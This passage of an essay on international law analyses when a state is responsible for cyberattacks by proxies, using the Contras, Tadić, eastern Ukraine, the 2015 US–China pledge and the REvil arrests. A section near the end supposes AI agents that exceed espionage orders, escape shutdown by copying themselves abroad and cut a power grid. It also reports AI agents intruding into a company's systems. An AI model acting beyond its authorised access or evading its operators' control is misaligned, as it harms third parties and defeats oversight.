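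- *Direction* is a continuing relationship in which the state guides the group without giving express orders. Chen and colleagues suggest Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example if anyone ever proves who was behind it.
- *Control* has caused most of the litigation, because courts have disagreed about how much of it is necessary.

If a contractor attacks a power grid because an intelligence officer told it to, the attack meets the instructions test. Conti, which mostly chose its own victims, fails all three tests (instructions, direction and control) for most of what it did. Under Article 8, encouragement, shelter, money, tools and toleration are not enough to make a group's act the state's, even combined with political sympathy.

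Article 7 makes a state responsible when a company with legal powers under Article 5 exceeds them, but the state is generally not responsible when a company that merely received instructions under Article 8 exceeds those instructions. This gives governments an odd incentive to hire private hackers quietly, since authorising them openly, as the United States has begun to do, may carry more legal risk.

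Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for a private act if it later acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran, but held that the continuing occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages.

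A state does not adopt a proxy's act merely by approving of it or benefiting from it. When Putin said in 2023 that the state had financed Wagner, he acknowledged a relationship but did not adopt any particular killing or raid. In the power-cut example, A would have to claim the blackout as its own, which would defeat the purpose of using a proxy. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide by international lawyers to the law on cyber operations, raises the possibility that a state could also adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to protect it from the victim's attempts to stop it.

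### The Contras and the CIA's other recruits

In the early 1980s the United States supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued, and the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* is still the starting point for arguments about whether a state controls a proxy.

The court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main Contra force, the FDN. The CIA provided intelligence on Sandinista troop movements and aircraft for dropping supplies. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, said in an affidavit that the CIA chose or approved the group's political leaders. He also said that the CIA told the fighters not to destroy farms and crops in 1983, but told them to destroy both in 1984. The CIA also prepared a manual explaining how to "neutralize" carefully selected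 judges, police and security officials.

Nicaragua argued that all this made the United States responsible for murders, kidnappings and torture by the Contras. The judges disagreed. They first asked whether the Contras depended on the United States so completely that the law should treat them as an organ of the United States. They thought the force had depended on American support during at least one period, but lacked evidence that the United States had used this dependence to run it. The Contras' core members had opposed the Sandinistas before the Americans arrived, and they went on fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984.

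The judges then asked whether the United States had controlled the abuses themselves. Even general control over a highly dependent force was not enough, because its members could have committed the abuses without American involvement. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place, and it could not. The United States was therefore responsible only for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including its support for the rebels.

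The court did attribute other attacks in the case to the United States. In late 1983 and early 1984, raiders blew up an underwater oil pipeline at Puerto Sandino, destroyed five oil storage tanks at the port of Corinto and mined several harbours. The raiders, whom the CIA called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", were not Contras. The CIA paid and instructed the men who laid the mines. American agents helped plan, direct and support the other raids, for which the United States provided a mother ship, speedboats and weapons.

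According to Chamorro, the CIA told the FDN to claim responsibility for the raids. In a television interview in May 1984, President Reagan said that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. The Contras' independence protected the United States from responsibility for their abuses, and it also provided a cover story for attacks that the CIA controlled much more closely. A's intelligence service could likewise attack B's grid with its own team and ask its militia to claim responsibility.

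An air raid on Managua's airport in September 1983 shows the limit of this reasoning. The rebel group ARDE claimed the attack and, according to a press report, had bought the plane from the CIA. The judges left the raid off the list of American attacks because they had no evidence that the CIA had planned it or that American personnel had taken part. Selling the plane was not enough, and A would be in a similar position if it merely gave a militia a server and a capable model.

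### From overall control back to effective control

The looser test comes from the criminal trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal tried him for crimes against non-Serb civilians after the takeover of Prijedor and the attack on the town of Kozarac in 1992, events summarised in the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade.

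In 1999 the appeal judges decided that it was, and they rejected effective control as the test for organised groups. The IRMCT's extract from their judgment, *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, explains that a member of such a group normally follows its rules and obeys its commander, so the state's overall control of the group is enough. A state has overall control if it both supports the group and helps organise, coordinate or plan its activity, even if it does not order each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges kept a stricter requirement of specific instructions.

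The International Court of Justice considered the same Bosnian Serb army in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had given the army extensive support and paid some of its officers, but the judges found that the army's leaders had kept some real independence, so it was not an organ of Serbia. They also found that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia instructed or effectively controlled the massacre. The court held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide but had not committed it (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

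According to Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found*, the court upheld effective control as customary law because looser tests would blur the line between private and state action. It did not rule out using overall control to decide whether a war was international, as the tribunal had done. Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serbs could therefore make the war international without making a massacre they committed count as Serbia's act.

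Most courts and scholars have followed the 2007 judgment. Chen and colleagues list the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland among the governments that apply effective control to cyber operations. Brazil accepts that tracing cyber operations is difficult but insists that this must not "serve as a justification to lower the bar" for attribution. Its statement appears in a collection of national positions by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

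### The separatists in eastern Ukraine

The most important recent case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. On 9 July 2025, the court ruled that Russia was responsible for the acts of the armed separatists who had proclaimed "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk. It held that from 11 May 2014 the separatists were de facto organs of Russia under Article 4. It did not use either overall control or effective control in the Nicaragua sense.

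The judges had much more evidence of control than those in the Nicaragua case. Senior members of the Russian military held command positions in the separatist forces from the start, and Russia gave orders on a range of strategic issues. It also supplied weapons on a large scale, including the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014. Russian artillery fired in support of the separatists when they were losing ground.

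In 1986 the judges had not been satisfied that the United States wholly devised the Contras' strategy and tactics, or that it gave them "direct and critical combat support". In almost the same words, the European judges found that Russia had done both for the separatists. They concluded that the separatists were completely dependent on Russia and "a mere instrument of that State". They reasoned that states could otherwise avoid their obligations by acting through groups whose independence was fictitious.

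This route is hard to establish, but it covers far more than Article 8. If a group is an organ, B does not have to connect each attack to an official, and Article 7 makes the state responsible even for attacks it did not authorise. *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) points out that Russia is responsible for the destruction of MH17 whether a Russian officer or a separatist fighter pressed the button.

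Confusingly, the judgment also uses the phrase "effective control" many times, mostly to mean Russia's control of territory. That control helps determine whether the people living there can rely on the European Convention on Human Rights against Russia. Khachatryan separates this question of jurisdiction from attribution, which concerns who acted and on whose behalf. Russia's control of Donetsk was a reason to apply the convention there, but it does not by itself make a hacker living there a Russian organ.

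| Test | What the victim must show | What then counts as the state's act | How it has worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | The group was the state's instrument, with no real independence | Everything the group did in that role | Contras: no. Bosnian Serb army: no. Separatists in eastern Ukraine: yes |
| Instructions or effective control | The state ordered the act, or controlled the specific operation | That act or operation | Contra abuses: no. CIA port attacks: yes. Srebrenica: no |
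| Overall control | The state supported an organised group and helped plan or coordinate its activity | The group's acts, without separate proof of orders | Bosnian Serb army: yes, in a criminal trial |

The Ukrainian case is of limited help with an attack by AI agents. The separatists fought for years, held territory and needed an outside supply of heavy weapons, all of which left evidence of their dependence. Even so, the judgment came eleven years after the events began. A few militiamen with a rented server would leave much less evidence of dependence, and after a single blackout there might be no pattern of behaviour to examine.

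### The four variants of the power cut

The following results assume that B can prove the facts.

| Variant | Instructions or effective control | Overall control | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contractor | Yes if A's service ordered or ran the attack; no if the company acted on its own | Doubtful, because the test is for organised armed groups | Article 5, if A gave the company governmental authority |
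| 2. Militia | No, because it chose the target itself | Only if A also helps plan or coordinate its activity | Article 4, if it depends completely on A |
| 3. Gang | No | No | Article 11, if A adopts the attack |
| 4. Disguise | Not needed | Not needed | Article 4: yes |

The choice between effective and overall control matters mainly for the militia, and even there it makes a limited difference. A arms and pays the militia, which is not enough under either test. Even under overall control, B would also need evidence that A's officers helped with the militia's wider planning, for example at regular meetings about its campaign against B, though they need not have discussed the power grid.

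In the contractor's case, A and B would mostly dispute the scope of the job. If A's service hired the company to map B's electricity network and the company then shut it down, A would argue that the attack exceeded its instructions. B might reply that the attack was incidental to the job, or that A had effective control of the whole operation. According to the commission's commentary on Article 8, a state with effective control remains responsible even if the group ignores a particular instruction. B could also invoke Article 5, under which A would be responsible even if the company had exceeded its instructions, but B would have to show that A had delegated governmental authority to the company rather than simply bought a service.

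A's relationship with the gang does not meet any control test. A may have broken a separate duty to act against the gang, but it would then be responsible for its own inaction, not for the blackout.

### What a group no longer needs from a sponsor

Open-weight models could make some of these tests even harder to meet. In the cases above, judges looked closely at what the state had given the group. The Contras received training and supply aircraft, and the separatists received artillery and missile launchers. This support was evidence of dependence because the groups could hardly have obtained it elsewhere. A militia that downloads a model may get for free much of the skill it once needed a state's trainers to teach. State A can want the attack just as much, and even encourage it, without having supplied the means.

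This weakens the case for complete dependence most. A militia that could carry on without A is not A's instrument, and the Contras' continued activity after American military aid ended counted against Nicaragua's claim that they were completely dependent. This also weakens the case for overall control, because the Tadić judges required material or operational support as well as a role in planning. If A's officers attend the militia's planning meetings but supply nothing, A can argue that the support requirement is not met.

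The instructions test doesn't depend on supplies. If an official of A tells the militia to black out B's capital, the attack is A's act even if the militia already has everything it needs. Open-weight models only make the instruction harder to prove, because they can replace deliveries and training courses that would have brought officials and fighters together and produced witnesses and paperwork. In this respect, the looser test that reformers favour is therefore more vulnerable to freely available AI than the strict one.

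The argument has limits, because the militia may need more than a model, such as expensive computing power, stolen passwords, details of the control systems in B's substations, or software flaws unknown to anyone else. An intelligence service is a likely source of all of these. Judges could treat such help much as they treated the intelligence and supply aircraft that the Contras received, as evidence of a close relationship but not proof of control. But a militia will need less of this help if its AI agents can find flaws and passwords themselves.

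The law may also give the right answer in some of these cases. A group that needs nothing from A and takes no orders from it is more independent than the Contras were, and it is reasonable to treat its acts as its own. The troubling cases are those in which A influences the group by other means, such as praising certain attacks in its state media or letting hackers know that they are safe from arrest as long as they choose victims abroad.

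### Proposals to require less control

According to Chen and colleagues, Nicholas Tsagourias and Michael Farrell wrote in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2020 that overall control may suit cyber operations better than effective control, because states tend to be involved indirectly, through informal ties that they can deny. States can also plan their involvement to stay just below the threshold of effective control. Hakmeh and colleagues, who studied Russian groups, similarly conclude that the high thresholds often let Russia avoid legal responsibility for its proxies.

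Antonio Cassese, one of the appeal judges in the Tadić case, also defended the looser test after the 2007 judgment, and the International Committee of the Red Cross supports it in its 2025 commentary on the Geneva Convention that protects civilians.

Another argument for the overall control test is that it gives sponsors better incentives. Under effective control, a sponsor lowers its legal risk by staying out of the details of its proxy's operations. Suppose A's officers remove the hospitals from the militia's list of targets. We would want them to do this, but it brings them closer to controlling the militia's operations. A is less likely to be held responsible if they hand over the money and leave. Under overall control, once A had helped plan the campaign, it would gain less from ignoring what the militia did and would have more reason to restrain the militia.

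The main objection to overall control is that states would have to answer for acts they did not choose. A might equip the militia to defend a border and help plan its patrols, and the militia might then attack B's power grid on its own initiative, using a model and servers that A knows nothing about. Under overall control, the attack could count as A's act, and B could take countermeasures against A even though A's government had never discussed the grid with anyone. A militia that wanted a war between A and B would have a way to start one. The judges in the Bosnian case similarly worried that responsibility would extend too far beyond a state's own conduct.

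Supporters can reply that A chose to build up an armed group and help run it, and that such groups often exceed their orders. That seems a fair reason to make A pay for some of the damage. It is a weaker reason to treat A as if it had ordered the blackout, particularly if B's response could be severe.

The looser test would affect all states that sponsor armed groups, including the United States and its partners. Under the overall control test, Nicaragua might well have won its claim about the Contras' abuses, since the judges found that the United States had organised the main force and that some operations were decided in close collaboration with American advisers. Governments that expect to back rebels again have a reason to prefer the stricter test.

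The overall control test would also miss many hackers. The tribunal designed it for organised armed groups with a chain of command, which loose collectives lack. Tsagourias and Farrell acknowledge this and discuss "soft control", in which a state influences hackers through shared beliefs and aims instead of orders. A test based on soft control would cover groups like KillNet, but its limits would be difficult to define. Ukraine publicly gave targets to its IT army but could not have identified most of the volunteers. If this kind of influence were enough, Ukraine might be responsible for a volunteer who went on to attack a Russian hospital.

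Chen and colleagues think overall control could become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states applied it and accepted it as law, but they consider it too early to say that this has happened. Article 55 also lets states agree on special rules by treaty, without waiting for custom to change.

### When the AI agent exceeds its orders

A state could also blame its AI agents, rather than people it says it did not control. A could admit that its intelligence service was running agents in B's networks, but say that it had ordered them only to gather information and that they cut the power on their own. It could even say that they had escaped. Other governments cannot dismiss such a claim as absurd, because in 2026 OpenAI's agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

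Chen and colleagues note that state responsibility has traditionally required human agency, which automated systems may obscure by acting with little or no human intervention. They describe no separate attribution rule for such systems. There are two ways to apply the existing rules.

The simpler approach treats the agent as a tool. An officer of A's intelligence service chose the model, gave it access and started it. Those are acts of a state organ under Article 4, and they caused the damage, much as launching a missile would if it hit the wrong building. On this view Article 7 is unnecessary, because a tool cannot have authority or exceed it.

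The alternative is to compare the agent to an official. Article 7 was not written with software in mind, but the reason for it applies. It would be strange if a government could escape responsibility because a program disobeyed, when it cannot do so because an officer did. The exception for private conduct would rarely help A, because an agent that runs on the service's machines for the service's purposes is not acting privately. Both approaches attribute the blackout to A if its own service deployed the agent.

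A would have a better chance of disputing the breach. Whether a state must have acted intentionally or carelessly to be responsible depends on the obligation. If A promised that its agents "will not disrupt" B's grid, the blackout breaks the promise regardless of what anyone intended. If A promised not to use agents "to disrupt" the grid, it can argue that the words refer to purpose, and that its purpose was espionage.

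A might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to comply. Article 23 of the 2001 Articles rules out this defence if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that releases a capable agent into a foreign electricity company's network would struggle to show that neither exception applies, especially now that unauthorised behaviour by agents is a known problem.

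A real escape would make the case harder. Suppose the agent copied itself to servers in another country, A tried to shut it down, and it attacked B's grid three weeks later. A still launched the agent, but whether the launch caused the blackout would be more open to dispute. B might then have a stronger case if it relied on A's own failures, such as poor containment or not warning B, than if it treated the attack as A's act.

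The excuse is much stronger if a contractor runs the agent. Article 7 does not apply to a company that only acts on instructions under Article 8. If A's service hired the company to map the grid and the company's agent shut it down, A can say that the attack went beyond the instructions, and the company can say the same about its agent. B would have to show that the service had effective control of the operation, or that its instructions were broad enough to cover the shutdown. An order to "put pressure on B's energy sector" might be broad enough, since instructions need not be detailed, but an order to collect network diagrams probably would not be.

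The prompts would usually be the best evidence of which order the agent received, but if the company ran an open-weight model itself, the company and A would both have reason to delete them.

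## Responsibility for supporting or tolerating a proxy

Even if the gang's attack on the power grid is not A's act, B may have a claim over A's own conduct, such as paying the gang, giving it passwords or failing to arrest its members. B would not have to prove that anyone in A's government ordered or controlled the attack. But B would be accusing A of a lesser wrong and might receive less compensation. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, for example, but awarded Bosnia no compensation for that breach because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia would have averted the killings by doing its duty.

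### Helping a state, helping a group and looking away

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles covers help to another *state*. A state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* discusses the rule in connection with the European governments that assist the American programme of lethal drone strikes.

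Lawyers disagree about what the helper must have known or intended. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commission's commentary adds that the helper must have meant to facilitate the wrongful act. Moynihan (2016), in a Chatham House paper on assistance in armed conflict and counterterrorism, treats a government as knowing if it deliberately avoids learning the truth when faced with credible evidence.

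Article 16 has a gap that matters for an agreement between only two countries. Suppose A and B have an AI agreement, and a third state, C, lends A a government data centre for an attack on B's grid. C is not bound by the agreement, so it is not responsible for helping A break it. To hold C responsible, B would have to show that the attack also broke a rule that binds C, such as the ban on coercive intervention.

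Article 16 also does not cover help to militias, companies or gangs, because it applies only to aid for "another State". According to an analysis on Just Security, an American law website, a government nevertheless runs a high legal risk if it aids an armed group's wrongful acts. Part of the risk comes from rules that forbid the support itself. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found that the United States had used force unlawfully by arming and training the Contras. Giving them money was not a use of force, but it was unlawful intervention. By that reasoning, A may have wronged B just by arming the militia, whoever chose the power grid as a target. If A supplied only a rented server and a downloadable model, B would have to argue that these resemble weapons or money, and no international court has decided whether they do.

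States can also ban knowing support in an agreement, as the United States and China did in 2015 for the theft of trade secrets. In the power-cut example, the gang received no support, so B's claim would have to rest on due diligence. This is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states when it knows the harm is coming from its territory.

### What Obama and Xi promised in 2015

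The 2015 pledge is the closest precedent for a US–China commitment on the use of AI. For years, American officials had accused Chinese military hackers of stealing from American companies, and in September 2015 news reports said that the US government was considering sanctions. President Xi Jinping arrived on a state visit later that month. On 25 September, President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (The White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

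Xi's version, in translation, covered online theft of intellectual property without mentioning the purpose of the theft. The American fact sheet applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both governments could therefore keep spying for national security, even by breaking into a company that made weapons.

They also agreed to cooperate. According to the fact sheet, quoted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, each country would, subject to national law, answer the other's requests for information about malicious activity, help collect electronic evidence, act against attacks coming from its territory and report on the progress of its investigations. The two presidents also announced a high-level dialogue and a hotline, but no penalty for breaking the pledge and no way to settle disputes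 over whether either country had broken it. The pledge, like the understandings of 2026, was not legally binding.

Xi told Obama that, with 1.3 billion people, he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone on Chinese soil. Obama said he could not vouch for every American either. But he could guarantee that his government did not sponsor such theft, and that it would take the matter seriously and enforce the law once it learned that private people were responsible. He hoped Xi would show him the same. This went further than the pledge on theft, because each government was also expected to act against thieves it had never supported.

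### The fall in intrusions

At first the pledge seemed to work. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting its interests. Since early 2013 these groups had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them belonging to American organisations and the rest to victims in 25 other countries. The number of intrusions under way fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years, and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

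But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributes it to several causes. Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under central control, while his campaign against corruption discouraged officials from using state resources for private jobs. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial espionage, the first such case against a foreign government's personnel. FireEye concluded that the pledge was only one part of a change already under way.

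Some of the decline may also reflect better hiding. Chinese army hackers had been careless enough to check their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the systems they used for attacks. MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* reports that many observers thought such groups had only become stealthier. Greg Austin, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy, thought China was probably moving from collecting everything it could to stealing selected information. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mostly through its own customers. One of the 72 groups it studied apparently stopped attacking American organisations, but kept using hacked American servers and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

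FireEye also noticed a dip just before Xi's visit, which it thought someone might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. If so, someone in authority could tell at least some of the hackers to stop. But the 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the Chinese state directed or supported them all to the same degree.

Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between the pledge and June 2016, but these intrusions did not clearly violate it. In several of them, FireEye saw the hackers collect passwords or package files but did not see any data leave the network. Other hackers were after navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. The pledge would have allowed stealing it for the navy but not for a Chinese manufacturer, and investigators could rarely see where the data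 went next.

### Boyusec and Huaying Haitai

In November 2017 the United States unsealed charges against three men from Boyusec, an internet security company in Guangzhou. The U.S. Department of Justice accused them of hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble between 2011 and May 2017. Trimble's losses allegedly occurred between December 2015 and March 2016, just after the pledge.

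The charges did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement. Security researchers had made that link, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*, and had identified Boyusec with a hacking group known as APT3. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei indictment (2017)* describes the company as a suspected contractor of the Ministry of State Security. The United States had thus publicly described a theft that would have broken the pledge if the Chinese state was behind it, without alleging state involvement in court.

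Prosecutors went further in December 2018, when they charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, with taking part in a hacking campaign that had continued into 2018. From 2014 the campaign focused on firms that manage other companies' computers, because access to one of these firms gave the hackers a way into its clients' systems. It reached victims in at least 12 countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that the two men acted "in association with" the ministry's Tianjin bureau. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, said the hackers had given Chinese intelligence access to sensitive business information.

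The phrase "in association with" could mean anything from taking orders to selling the results. The announcement also names no Chinese company that received the stolen secrets, although the pledge concerned theft meant to benefit companies. Neither case has gone to trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

China denied all the accusations. In 2013, when a security company accused a Chinese army unit of years of commercial theft, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the claim irresponsible and unprofessional. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance began a few months later and gave Beijing a counter-accusation that it has used ever since. After the Huaying Haitai charges, the ministry accused Washington of inventing facts and said that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. Xi had promised almost exactly this in 2015, so the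 ministry was also claiming that China had kept his pledge.

### What "knowingly" left to prove

To show that China had broken the pledge through a contractor, the United States would have needed evidence for four things:

1. The contractor stole business secrets, and did not just break into a network.
2. The purpose was to give companies a competitive advantage.
3. Part of the Chinese government supported the contractor, for example by paying it.
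4. The government knew that its support was going towards this kind of theft.

The published evidence is strongest on the theft itself. A ministry might have hired Huaying Haitai for the national-security spying that the pledge allowed, while employees used the same tools and stolen passwords to take commercial secrets on the side. The ministry would then have supported the company, but it would have knowingly supported the theft only if its officers knew about it. What a Tianjin officer knew while doing his job would normally count in law as the state's knowledge, though Beijing could still claim politically that a local office had misbehaved.

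"Support" is also hard to define for a contractor like i-Soon, which stole emails first and looked for a buyer afterwards. An agency that bought stolen secrets once might say it had not supported the theft, because the theft was already over. By the tenth purchase, it would be hard to deny that the agency was knowingly keeping the thief in business.

Obama's standard at the news conference suggests a way round the problem of proving what a state knew. Once Washington has named a contractor and handed over evidence, Beijing can no longer say it was unaware, and any later payment to the contractor is much easier to call knowing support. But by giving this warning, Washington also reveals to a guilty ministry what the investigators have found.

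A promise not to "conduct or knowingly support" AI attacks on power grids would avoid some of these difficulties. A blackout is easier to notice than copied files, and B would not need to find out who benefited from it commercially. But the word "AI" would give A a defense if it paid the militia to attack the grid and the militia chose to use AI agents. A could say that it had knowingly supported an attack, but not one with AI. This claim would be hard to refute if the model were open-weight, because the militia could have downloaded it without telling anyone.

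### Corfu Channel and the duty to act

A state can be found in breach of its duty of due diligence without proof that it supported a proxy. In the best-known case, two British destroyers struck mines on 22 October 1946 in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, the strait between Corfu and the mainland, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. In 1949 the court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about them.

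That was enough to make Albania responsible. It should have told ships about the minefield, and could at least have warned the destroyers as they approached, but it did nothing. The judges said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other ...". Three weeks after the explosions, Britain had swept the strait for mines without permission. It argued that it was collecting evidence, but the judges held that it had violated Albania's sovereignty.

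UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. A danger's presence on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew about it. The same court similarly held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants, because Iran knew of the danger and had the means to respond.

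In the power-cut example, both A and the third country that hosts the rented servers might owe B this duty. A's police know about the gang and leave it alone. The third country probably knows nothing until B tells it, but from then on it could order the hosting company to disconnect the servers. If it doesn't, it might breach the duty before A does, provided A's police know only that the gang exists and not what it is planning.

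In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, applied similar ideas to hacking. Under their voluntary norms, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. They also should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure contrary to their legal obligations. The experts wrote separately that states *must* not use proxies to commit such wrongful acts, and *should* try to ensure that non-state actors do not commit them from their territory. They evidently considered using proxies more serious than failing to stop non-state actors.

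All these phrases depend on a wrongful act, a concept that fits criminals awkwardly. If A has nothing to do with the gang, the gang's attack is a crime, but gangs are not parties to treaties and generally cannot break the rules that bind states. A could therefore argue that no internationally wrongful act took place on its territory. The Corfu Channel wording suits B better because it applies if the attack harmed B's rights.

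### Binding law or good manners

Governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a legal obligation or only expected conduct, as the voluntary norms suggest. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) examines the positions states have published on this question. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are among those that consider it binding. The United States and Britain both said in 2021 that they had not seen enough state practice to establish such a rule, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts.

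Supporters of a binding rule can point out that the judges in the Corfu Channel case referred to a state's territory without limiting the duty to mines or ships. They can argue that servers are also on a state's territory, so the rule should cover them even without state practice specific to computers. Sceptics reply that due diligence describes how careful a state must be when another rule imposes a duty on it, as in environmental law, and does not create duties of its own. They also have a practical reason for caution, because much of the world's internet traffic passes through American data centres, and a binding duty could expose the United States to complaints about attacks that merely crossed its territory.

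If due diligence is binding, B can respond to A's inaction with countermeasures. If it isn't, B can respond only in ways that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats. The disagreement has also affected UN cyber talks. Digital Watch reports that near the end of a five-year round, the EU, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that the draft said too little about due diligence.

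Those who accept the duty disagree about what a state has to know. A 2021 UN expert report describes a state as knowing if it is aware of the wrongful act or another state has notified it in good faith. This is *actual* knowledge, whereas a *constructive* knowledge standard would also make a state responsible for what it ought to have known. The Corfu Channel judgment does not settle the matter. According to a footnote in a United Nations paper on the subject, the word "knowingly" appears in the English text but not in the French. If actual knowledge is necessary, A's police could protect their government from responsibility for the gang by never investigating it.

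The other open question is when the duty begins. The 2021 experts expected states to take feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop wrongful activity, but did not ask them to monitor everything on their networks. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual* was that a state had to act against operations under way or about to start, but had no general duty to prevent ones that might happen later. Environmental law is stricter. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities require a state to take "all appropriate measures" in advance to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk.

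The commission may eventually clarify some of this. In 2025 it added due diligence to its programme and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. In a lecture at the University of Cambridge (2026), she discussed whether the International Court of Justice had opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, surveys past practice without deciding whether due diligence is an independent obligation. When the members debated the report in July, Mario Oyarzábal agreed that a firm position would be premature but asked for a fuller analysis of what a state "ought to have known" (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). He thought that better technology raises the standard for what a state should know, particularly in cyberspace.

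In late May, the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026) listed the outcome as "work in progress". The commission took more than four decades to complete its articles on state responsibility. If the United States and China want an agreement in the next few years, they can't wait for the commission to finish its work on due diligence.

### Biden, Putin and the ransomware gangs

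In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the American East Coast. The company closed the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with the hackers because they were in Russia.

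Biden repeated this to Putin in Geneva in June, and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. In early July another gang, REvil, used software from the company Kaseya to attack up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later. Afterwards he told reporters that he expected Russia to act against ransomware from its soil "even though it's not sponsored by the state", if the United States supplied enough information about who was responsible. The Kremlin replied that it was ready to cooperate but had received no requests from American agencies in the past month.

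Biden's demand closely resembles due diligence as the UN experts described it, in which one state notifies another and then expects it to act. But the United States had just taken the position that due diligence was not a general legal obligation in cyberspace, so Biden was asking Russia to do something that his own government thought the law did not require. This may have made the demand easier to make, since the United States was not accepting the same obligation for itself.

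For a while the approach seemed to produce results. Experts from both governments met, and the Americans passed on information about suspects. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced the arrests of the 14 alleged REvil members and the seizure of more than 400 million roubles and 20 luxury cars. An American official said that one of those arrested was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack.

Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later. In April a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the channel on cybersecurity. The prosecutions continued on a smaller scale. The charges covered stolen payment cards and malware but not the attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison. Four others received five-year sentences in June 2025, but the court released them because of time already spent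 in custody.

Russia's conduct before the invasion is fairly easy to judge by the conditions UNIDIR describes. The United States had told Russia about the gangs, and the arrests proved that the FSB could find them. Russia's conduct afterwards is harder to judge. Russia could say that it had put the men on trial and could not prove the ransomware attacks without American evidence. The United States could answer that Russian police hardly needed foreign help to investigate a gang in their own cities, and that Moscow had made the arrests for diplomatic advantage. Due diligence requires a reasonable effort, not a conviction, so a state that wants to protect a gang has many ways to make a poor effort look reasonable.

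Notification still helped by narrowing the dispute. After July 2021, Moscow could argue about whether it had done enough, but it could not credibly deny knowing of REvil. In the power-cut example, B would also strengthen its claim against A by reporting the gang as soon as it had a name or an address.

### Can releasing a model breach the duty?

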